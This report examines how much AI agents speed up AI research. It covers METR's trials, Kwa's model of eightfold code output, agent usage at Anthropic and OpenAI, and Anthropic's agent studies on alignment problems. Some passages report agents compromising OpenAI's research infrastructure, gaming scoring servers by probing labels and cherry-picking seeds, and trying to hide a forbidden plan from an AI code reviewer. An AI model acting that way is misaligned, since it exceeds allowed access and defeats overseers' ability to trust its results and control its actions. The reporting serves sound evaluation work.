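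METR (2026) explains why these adjustments make speed-ups hard to measure. In its example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The same work now takes six hours, a speed-up of $8/6 \approx 1.33$, as Amdahl's law predicts. But if the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of task, they make eight code changes instead of four. That day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which suggests a speed-up of $12/8 = 1.5$.

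The gain in value lies between the two. The lower figure leaves out the benefit of dividing the day differently, while the higher one counts the extra code changes at the time they used to take, although the engineer hadn't thought them worth that much time. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises by a factor of about 1.41. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that the three measures always fall in this order for someone who divides their time to get the most value, provided that doubling the amount of every task done doubles the value.

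Cunningham and Whitfill point out that the higher figure can overstate the gain by any factor when people use AI for extra tasks of little value, like the dashboard that a project hardly needed. They call these "Cadillac tasks". In another study, METR (2026) compared the time seven of its staff spent on tasks using a coding agent to an AI judge's estimate of how long the tasks would have taken without one. The estimated times were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the actual times. METR treats these ratios as an upper bound on productivity gains, because people choose which tasks to do with an agent partly by how much time it saves.

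### Kwa's estimate from eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate how much the extra code speeds up research. Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone have probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He measures this as researcher uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to do everything to get the same benefit. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his argument.

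Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, which is roughly the median of what people told him they found reasonable. He also assumes that AI doesn't speed up anything except coding, that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. With a Cobb-Douglas function, the uplift is then

$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

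where $U$ is researcher uplift, $M$ is the increase in code output and $\beta$ is the share of time that coding took before AI.

This uses one particular assumption about how well code can replace other work. To test others, Kwa introduces $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution. At $\sigma = 0$ the proportions are fixed, at $\sigma = 1$ the function is Cobb-Douglas, and higher values mean that code replaces other work more easily. He also introduces $g$, the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. This differs from $M$ because people may also change how many hours they spend coding. For any $\sigma$ other than 1,

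$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

For example, at $\sigma = 2$ the first equation becomes $U = (g+1)/2$. Putting this and $M = 8$ into the second gives $g^2 = 4g + 4$, so $g \approx 4.8$ and $U \approx 2.9$. Kwa's results for a range of values are surprisingly similar:

| $\sigma$ | Speed-up per hour of coding ($g$) | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift ($U$) |
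|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, people spend less time coding as it gets faster, so eight times as much code must mean that coding became far more than eight times faster. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, people spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the extra code.

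These two effects nearly cancel because 8 is close to $e^2 \approx 7.39$. If $L$ stands for $\ln M$, Kwa's approximation for values of $\sigma$ near 1 can be written as

$$\ln U \approx \beta L + (\sigma - 1)\,\beta(1-\beta)\,L\left(\frac{L}{2} - 1\right)$$

In the last brackets, the $-1$ reflects the smaller speed-up per hour that a higher $\sigma$ implies, and $L/2$ reflects the greater value of that speed-up. They cancel when $L = 2$, or $M = e^2$. At $M = 8$, $L$ is about 2.08, so under the formula each unit of $\sigma$ changes the uplift by only about 2%.

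Kwa's model also rules out fixed proportions. If coding took half the time and every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, even instantaneous coding could only double the output of code and research, so nobody would have a reason to write eight times as much code. Kwa thinks $\sigma$ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean coding has become more than 23 times faster and takes less than 17% of people's time.

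The uplift depends much more on the share of time spent coding. By the same formula, it would be $8^{0.3} \approx 1.9$ if coding had taken 30% of the time and $8^{0.7} \approx 4.3$ if it had taken 70%. Kwa says he is very uncertain about the share and that a fuller analysis should vary it.

He also considers the case where AI speeds up writing routine code much more than writing important code. For example, if each took half of coding time, routine code might have become 22.6 times faster to write and important code only 2.8 times. The uplift would then be 2.49. It ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the cases he finds plausible.

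The most serious objections are that eight times as many lines may not mean eight times as much useful code. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is 4.4 times. Kwa's model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

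People may also produce code that hardly helps their research. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming every dependency between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. His colleague Nate Rush thinks the code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of it nearly worthless, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code. The Cobb-Douglas uplift would then be only $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.6$. Since 2.5 is far from $e^2$, the cancellation would also disappear, and the uplift would be about 1.7 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 1.5 at $\sigma = 2$.

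Other readers questioned the assumption that people divide their time to get the most research done. Much of the new code may be for products such as Claude Code, and writing it can make sense for a company without advancing research. Employees may also get credit for merging more code than the research needs, because merged code is easy to count. One developer wrote that coding agents let their team test more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before.

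These objections also weaken the evidence against fixed proportions. Kwa infers from the extra code that code can replace other work, but people may be writing more code than is useful. Anthropic's estimate that AI had sped up its progress by "well short of" a factor of two doesn't settle the matter, because overall progress also depends on computing power. Kwa suggests reducing the uncertainty by taking samples of human and AI code, having an AI delete every line it can without changing what the code does, and comparing how much is left.

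## What changed when AI assistants went from answering questions to running the work?

AI companies have moved from assistants that answer questions to agents that do the work. Anthropic says that in 2023 and 2024 its staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their editors. By 2026, agents were running code themselves and passing hours of work to other agents. This shift is the closest thing to a real comparison between a team with a predictor and a team with research agents.

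The comparison is loose because a chatbot can write code, which a predictor doesn't do, and because chatbots' answers in those years were less reliable than a good predictor's would be. Evidence from the chatbot years may therefore overstate how much a predictor would help with execution and understate how much it would help with insight. The comparison is also loose because the companies' models improved and their computing power grew while their staff switched to agents.

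### More code per engineer

Anthropic counts the lines of code its engineers merge into the company's shared codebase. The daily number per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose more steeply in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few percent before the coding agent Claude Code launched in February 2025.

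The most important years for this question are 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic's staff had chatbots and the company released better models, yet engineers didn't merge more code. One likely reason is that with a chatbot, as with a predictor, a person still has to run and debug the code.

An agent can investigate a problem and test a fix itself. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two to three days.

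The models also became far more capable over the same period. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, 180 times as long as in 2024. An agent built on the 2024 model might have been useless no matter how much freedom it had.

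Two of Anthropic's other measurements show how much a better model can add when the way of working stays the same. In one, Claude speeds up code that trains a small AI model by repeatedly rewriting and timing it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These figures depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, but both models worked in the same loop, so autonomy can't explain the difference in their results. In the other measurement, which uses real Claude Code sessions, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, as judged by another copy of Claude.

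Merged code is a poor measure of research. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Some of the code also did jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it was unlikely to assign anyone to them. This is one reason to be careful with Kwa's inference from code output to researchers' productivity.

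Measuring output by merged code also undervalues predictors, because a team merges less code when a forecast persuades it not to build a useless experiment.

### How much the agents do without help

OpenAI found that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every workday of human labour. That is roughly one agent running around the clock per person, on average. Before June, the agents' total running time had still been below the total human working time. These figures don't measure output, because an agent that spends six hours on a failed approach adds as much running time as one that spends six hours on a successful one.

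The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day for agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that top researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers, an eight-hour day costs $1,200, so the heaviest users' agents cost up to 19 times as much as a researcher. Agents cost only about $4 an hour in small alignment experiments, but that price may not hold for larger projects.

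OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025. It rose as researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, more. But OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly, and that would probably have led to more experiments even without agents.

Agents mostly took over execution. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the text.

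Some of this help resembles answering questions. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could bring experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined. A question-answering system could have provided part of this help if researchers had shown it the right logs.

On longer tasks, the agents often still needed human help. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, Udinmwen reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a finished model).

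A success rate of 46% limits how much an agent can do overnight. Suppose a researcher leaves it three tasks, each depending on the one before. If the agent has a 46% chance of success on each, it finishes all three without help only about 10% of the time ($0.46^3 \approx 0.10$). If the tasks don't depend on each other, it finishes 1.4 of them on average. The researcher gains something in either case, but still has to check in the morning which results are usable.

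OpenAI also lost some research time after discovering in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it planned to release. It later placed further restrictions on one class of models, Astra, because of their possible hacking abilities. Astra's share of computing power fell sharply the following week, but researchers switched to other models and total computing use hardly changed. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so such pauses would have to be much longer or more frequent to cancel a large speed-up.

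### Do people finish their tasks sooner?

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 to try to measure how much time AI saves or adds, which code counts and running times don't show. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

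That result describes the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date. In August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

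METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

A few such tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer submits nine tasks that each take five hours without AI, and AI saves 4% of that time. The total falls from 45 hours to 43.2. If the developer had also submitted one task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2, the total would have fallen from 65 hours to 45.2, a saving of 30%.

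A second problem was that some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and then found it hard to report how long each task had taken. The trial was therefore least accurate at measuring one of an agent's main advantages over a predictor, which is that people can do other work while it runs. The trial also compared AI with no AI, so it can't separate the value of an agent from that of a chatbot.

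Even the first trial was weaker evidence of a slowdown than it seemed. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimated that if the results of repeated trials varied as much as they do in medicine and economics, they could plausibly range from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to tasks taking 193% more.

People's own estimates are much higher than the trial results. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster, but expects the true March figure to be somewhat below four times.

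Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what the fourfold figure would mean if it measured researcher uplift in Kwa's sense, a speed-up of everything employees do, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

METR had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, which the company used in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. It also cited its earlier research on how badly people estimate such effects. These objections mean that a reported fourfold gain could be very different from the real gain, but they don't show that AI saves little time.

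### Has research as a whole become faster?

Faster coding helps research only if nothing else holds it back. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much the whole process had sped up at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

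METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From this and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

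The data included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest steady progress except for one sudden jump at Mythos. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the scores, and other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers it to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

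Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence because it had several plausible readings.

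Anthropic's figures were close to METR's, at least in private. In August, the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but still below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

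### How much of the faster progress is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) isn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

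Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, which would mean less than 1.5 times. His argument concerns the computing power that researchers use for experiments, rather than the compute that goes into training the final model. If AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. Some of the resulting progress then comes from the extra experiments. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

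$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\, C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, whether by people or AI, and $C$ is computing power for experiments. To triple software progress through labour alone, labour would have to increase 7.4 times ($3^{1/0.55}$). If computing power grows as fast as labour, each only has to triple.

Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as an effect of AI. If a company buys more hardware only because agents can now use it, one could credit the extra progress to the agents or to the hardware. The distinction matters when comparing agents with predictors, because a group that has agents but can't afford more hardware should expect a smaller gain than Anthropic's.

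In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) adds that AI progress became easier for a time, for example because of reinforcement learning. This would have helped researchers whatever assistants they used.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, draws a different lesson from the same figures. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Suppose half of normal progress comes from better algorithms and half from more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, because $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 = 2$. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, labour has to rise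 by a factor of $3^2 = 9$.

Cotra's range for this step is 4 to 9. Her rough guess for the present is 10, because each further improvement is harder to find. Staff at Anthropic informally report about 12. These numbers depend on the simple model and on METR being right about AI's share, but they illustrate how a very large gain in labour can produce a much smaller gain in research.

### How much of the gain comes from autonomy?

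A clean experiment would give some researchers agents and give others the same model in a form that can only answer questions. The companies' records cover only two of the four combinations needed to separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of better models:

| | Models of 2024 | Models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers questions | Code output unchanged | Not measured |
| AI runs the work | Not measured | Eight times as much code |

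A team with a good predictor belongs in the top right cell. If chatbots as capable as the 2026 models would have doubled code output, autonomy would account for the remaining factor of four, or for only a factor of two if those chatbots would have quadrupled it.

One of Anthropic's tests gives some idea of what a capable model can contribute to research just by answering questions, without taking any actions. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier.

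But Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher had made a mistake. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance whether their next step is good, so they would have to work out when to follow the advice. The gain from answers alone could therefore be well below what readers might expect from the 64% figure.

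Autonomy probably explains much of the increase in code. Output stayed flat while chatbots improved and started to rise when Claude began running code. The work Claude took over is largely repeated small steps that a person using a chatbot has to do themselves. Autonomy had a smaller effect on overall progress. METR's central estimates are that AI made progress about 1.8 times as fast in the past year, but this includes the effect of better answers, so autonomy can account for only part of the speedup.

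This comparison could miss some earlier gains from autonomy, because Claude Code existed for about eight months of METR's nineteen-month baseline. Developers in METR's first trial were slower with AI during those months, which suggests the missing gains were small. But they were working on open-source software, and Anthropic's own researchers may have benefited more from the tools.

All these figures are for agents working under human direction. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI still choose the problems and decide which results to pursue, and METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. A fully autonomous agent might be faster because it never waits for a person, or it might waste more experiments on bad ideas.

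The figures also mostly describe work on making AI more capable. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached a conclusion. Agents that write and debug training code should help empirical alignment research in much the same way as they help capabilities research. But the doubling METR measured is in benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and many alignment questions have no such score.

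## How fast have autonomous agents worked on alignment problems?

Anthropic has also tested agents on alignment research, in two studies from April and August 2026. In both, people chose the problem and built a test to score each attempt, and the agents worked on their own for days. The agents beat the human results Anthropic compared them with. The comparisons are uneven, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but the studies show how quickly agents run experiments. Agents have done much worse when they had to invent something new or work without a score.

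### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The April study is about weak-to-strong supervision. Developers normally train a model on answers that people have checked. If a future model knows more than its trainers, some of those answers will be wrong, and the model may learn to copy the errors. Wen and colleagues simulated this with two small language models. The weaker one, with half a billion parameters, labeled the training data, and the stronger one, with four billion, had to learn from those labels without copying the weaker model's mistakes. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

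The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

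Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, or 800 hours combined, and their best method reached 0.97. The copies shared a forum and code store, and each had its own workspace and access to a server that returned the PGR for any set of predictions.

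Another of the agents' methods, which scored 0.75, checks whether the weak teacher gave the same label to training examples that the strong model represents similarly internally. It then trains on the half of the data where the labels fit best. Wen and colleagues found most of the methods simple and intuitive but describe this one as alien. The agents also succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

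Whether the agents were faster than human researchers depends on the unit of measurement. The figures below for humans are based on eight-hour days and a rate of $150 an hour, which is what Anthropic paid researchers in its August study.

| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 7 days | 5 days |
| Working time | about 112 hours | 800 hours |
| PGR reached | 0.23 | 0.97 |
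| Cost | about $16,800 in pay | about $18,000 in model use and training |

The agents took slightly less calendar time than the researchers and raised the score by much more. They also worked far more hours. The researchers raised the score by 0.23 in 112 hours and the agents by 0.74 in 800, so an hour of human work raised it about twice as much. But an agent's hour cost only $22, and nine agents can work through the night. Anthropic would have needed 20 people to put in 800 hours in an ordinary working week.

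The comparison favours the agents in some ways. The researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent their own and had the researchers' code to start from. Nobody knows how much more of the gap the two researchers would have closed with five more days. The agents' five days also exclude the time people spent building the tests, which Wen and colleagues describe as a substantial effort. But the agents closed nearly all of the gap, and the last part is often the hardest to close.

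### Did the methods work elsewhere?

To test whether the agents' methods work on other datasets, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and coding, where the strong model has to judge whether a solution is correct. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at judging code. It relies on the strong model's guesses before training, which are much less accurate for code.

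Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems. The score rose by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied it badly, because they tried only one simple way of getting the large model's initial guesses. A single attempt with one method is weak evidence either way. But if methods from small models often fail on large ones, the agents' 0.97 overstates how much usable research they produced.

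The agents also found shortcuts. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and picked that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the code against tests to check whether it worked. Others used the scoring server to discover correct labels by changing one prediction at a time. If the PGR rose, the new prediction was right. Some agents trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result.

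None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught using them, but when they patched the tests, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

All this takes human time that the 800 hours don't include. Still, Wen and colleagues write that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. If that is typical of problems with a clear score, checking would take less time than the agents save.

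### Ten alignment failures in two days each

For the August study, Chen and colleagues chose ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, looking for ways to train the fault out of a small open model with two to seven billion parameters.

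Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. For example, a method that closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores

$$\sqrt[3]{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 33\%$$

although the ordinary average is 47%. A method that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving the easiest one.

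The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw.

The methods made the trained models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. The methods passed Chen and colleagues' check for lost abilities because it reliably detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

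The results also depended on people choosing several good tests. When one team had a single benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%).

Higher scores didn't always mean a safer model, either. For two faults, Chen and colleagues took methods from different points in the ranking and tested them in conversations with an AI auditor, which rates bad behaviour from 1 to 10. For deception, a method from the middle of the ranking lowered the rating from 7.5 to 5.4, while the winning method lowered it only to 5.7. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method lowered it from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner to 2.1. Four methods per fault are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that much of the improvement in score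 between the middle and the top of the ranking did little to reduce bad behaviour.

Cheating was a smaller problem than in April. Most of the flagged runs, 2.4% of the total, were the resubmitted models already mentioned. In others, agents trained on data that copied a benchmark's format, or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer that approves code. Only one of these attempts reached the top three for its fault, and none became a winning method. The test's design probably helped. The April agents submitted predictions, which let them work out the correct labels, whereas the August agents had to submit a trained model.

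### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers to propose training methods for the same benchmarks. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten faults. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Chen and colleagues implemented the resulting 30 ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The researchers never saw any results and couldn't revise their ideas.

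The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. That average includes three faults where every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's other abilities. On the four faults where a valid human idea scored above zero, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours, ranging from under 3 hours for prompt injection to 14.5 for jailbreaks. Their methods kept improving after that. On jailbreaks, the best valid human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%. On sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%.

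The agents and the researchers put in similar numbers of labour hours. Five agents working for 6.4 hours put in 32 hours, while the researchers put in at most 240 hours over the seven faults, or about 34 per fault. At $4 an hour for agents and $150 for researchers, that comes to about $130 for the agents and up to $5,100 per fault for the researchers, excluding GPU costs.

Taking the best of about 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' final results, but it inflates their early results less because they had made fewer attempts in the first hours. The researchers may also not have been the strongest available, and Chen and colleagues point out that people at leading AI companies might have had more time and better reasons to develop their ideas. The lack of feedback matters most, though, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison of people with agents.

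### How long did each experiment take?

The study doesn't report a cycle time, but its figures set an upper limit. If all ten teams ran for the full 48 hours, the agents worked for $10 \times 5 \times 48 = 2{,}400$ hours. They produced 1,601 methods, so

$$C \le \frac{2{,}400 \text{ hours}}{1{,}601 \text{ methods}} \approx 1.5 \text{ hours per method}$$

The true average is shorter, because teams could stop early once their scores levelled off. The sycophancy team tried 221 methods, so its agents can't have averaged more than about 65 minutes per method. Training took about 30 minutes of each pass. The agents spent the rest scoring the model, reading earlier results, searching the literature, writing the code and describing the method in a short paper.

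At 1.5 hours a pass, one agent completes 16 passes a day and a team of five completes 80. That is a third of the speed in the earlier invented example, where a pass took 30 minutes.

The time a person would need for the same experiments depends on how long they spend on each one. Twenty minutes would be enough to change a setting and start a run. Two hours is a more realistic minimum for writing and debugging a new training method without a coding agent, and half a day would not be unusual. This table assumes that runs continue in the background while the person prepares the next one:

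| Person's time per method | Methods per 8-hour day | 160 methods (about one fault) | All 1,601 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 24 | 7 working days | 67 working days, or 3 months |
| 2 hours | 4 | 8 weeks | a year and a half |
| 4 hours | 2 | 16 weeks | 3 years |

Five agents needed at most two days for one fault. At two hours per method, a person needs 8 weeks, or 56 days, which is 28 times as long. The factor of 28 breaks down as

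$$5 \times 3 \times 1.4 \times 1.33 \approx 28$$

Most of the gap between the agents and one person comes from the number of agents and how long they work. There are five agents, and they work 24 hours a day instead of 8, seven days a week instead of five. They also do each experiment faster, in 1.5 hours instead of 2. Using five people would reduce the gap to a factor of 5.6, although they would cost far more than the agents.

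A good predictor might also help a person tell in advance which of the 160 experiments would fail, so they could skip those.

The advantage shrinks when experiments take longer. In another part of the August study, twelve agents spent seven days training a model with 32 billion parameters to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. They submitted 341 versions of the model, or about 28 per agent, one every six hours. A person who needs two hours of work per experiment could start 20 in a five-day week, given enough hardware. One agent therefore does the work of 1.4 people here, compared with 5.6 in the small experiments. Some failures may appear only in runs that last for days, where an agent's speed would help even less.

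### Can agents train a current model?

The small models in these studies are much less capable than the ones companies sell. In an early test on a stronger model, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce the same ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent was slightly less capable than the model it was training, as people might be when they train future models. It could create training data but not change the training method.

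The agent tested more than 50 solutions in around 60 hours, or about one every 70 minutes. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on conversations with an AI auditor, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent's solution used about 2,400 training examples, while the developers of Tülu 3, an open model, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers.

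The agent optimised its solution for the same audit that produced its score, and that audit covered only ten faults. Anthropic's own alignment training has to deal with many more, so the result doesn't mean that an agent can replace that training in two and a half days. But it is more encouraging than the April attempt on Claude Sonnet 4, because this agent searched for a solution on the large model itself, whereas Wen and colleagues had transferred a method from a small one.

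### Better ideas or more attempts?

The contest with the 28 researchers can also be measured in attempts. If each team worked at a steady pace for 48 hours, these are rough estimates of how many methods the agents had tried when they passed the best human idea:

| Fault | Human ideas | Agents' methods before passing the best one |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 46 |
| Deception | 6 | 33 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 34 |
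| Prompt injection | 3 | 9 |

The agents needed three to nine times as many attempts as the researchers, so their individual attempts seem to have been worse than the researchers' ideas on these four faults. The agents won because they could see what had failed and try again.

The two best ideas for deception support this. The researcher and the agents arrived at the same central method, training the model to give its own honest answers even under pressure, but their refinements differed. The researcher called the proposal's settings "starting values to tune" but had no chance to tune them. The agents kept adjusting until their version closed 82% of the gap.

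Starting from a researcher's idea didn't help the agents either. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches in which the agents began with one of the human ideas and could abandon it later, and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The scores were similar, which suggests that the starting point hardly matters after 150 attempts with feedback. This doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, because all the agents had read a survey of published research.

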